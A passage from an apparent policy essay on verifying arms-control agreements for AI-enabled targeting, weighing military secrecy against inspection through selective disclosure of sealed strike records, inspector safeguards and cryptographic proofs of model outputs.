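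Armed forces also have reason to distrust inspectors. Reports in 1999 revealed that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. A government that remembers this will ask who employs each inspector and where any copied material goes. Türkiye raised a related concern at the September meeting, saying that the expert group's report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

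This objection is much weaker when inspectors ask a narrow question. They do not need the source code to find out whether a person ordered an attack, and selective disclosure lets the army open one part of a sealed record while keeping the rest closed.

| Question | Least the army would have to show | What an enemy could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person order this attack? | The command and its time, matched with the weapon's log | Little, after a delay |
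| Did a trained model propose the target? | The source of the nomination | That the army uses such a model |
| Was the information old? | The dates of the images and database entries | Something about how often the army updates them |
| Did the officer examine the evidence? | Files opened, times and what the screen showed | Possibly sensors, informants and methods |
| Does the model often mistake buses for military trucks? | Test results, or supervised tests of the model | Weaknesses to exploit |

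The first two rows concern machine engagement and contribution, which an army could disclose at fairly low risk. The fourth concerns reliance, which an inspector can't check without seeing much of what the officer saw. Secrecy is therefore most justified for reliance, even though reliance matters most to human control. A national inspector with security clearance could check it and leave the rest to international inspectors, but foreigners would have to trust the national inspector's judgement.

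Other safeguards can reduce the risk further. The chemical weapons treaty lets a state reject individual inspectors in advance. A targeting treaty could do the same, delay access by a year, and let inspectors view sensitive video only on the army's premises, without taking copies. Each safeguard also has drawbacks. For example, an army that can reject inspectors may reject the competent ones, and inspectors who cannot take copies cannot ask outside specialists for help.

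Secrecy also protects armies from embarrassment, which is a much worse reason for it. Iran has known since the day of the strike that a missile hit the school in Minab. If the Pentagon disclosed whether an officer dismissed an alert about old data, Iran would learn little that could help it hide a missile launcher. An army should therefore have to explain what harm a particular disclosure would do, and someone outside its chain of command should decide whether the explanation is adequate.

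### A verdict from 2021

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but urged the government to develop ways to verify future agreements.

The verdict still broadly holds for a ban on capabilities. Investigators can now sometimes prove that an army has a capability, as Ukrainian specialists appear to have done with Russian drones whose code was unencrypted, but they still cannot prove that an army lacks one.

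The verdict was too sweeping even in 2021 when applied to a promise about how an army uses its weapons. Hash functions were already in wide use, and the proposal for sealed strike records was eight years old. Since then, cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output have become practical enough to test on large language models.

Nobody has yet built the recorders or found a sure way to detect unrecorded attacks, and no government has agreed to try the parts that already work. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges of national practice for the next stage of the Geneva talks, and India made a similar suggestion. Two or three states could use those exchanges for a first trial, in which they would seal the records of a joint exercise, deposit the hashes with a neutral government and let one another's inspectors choose which records to open.
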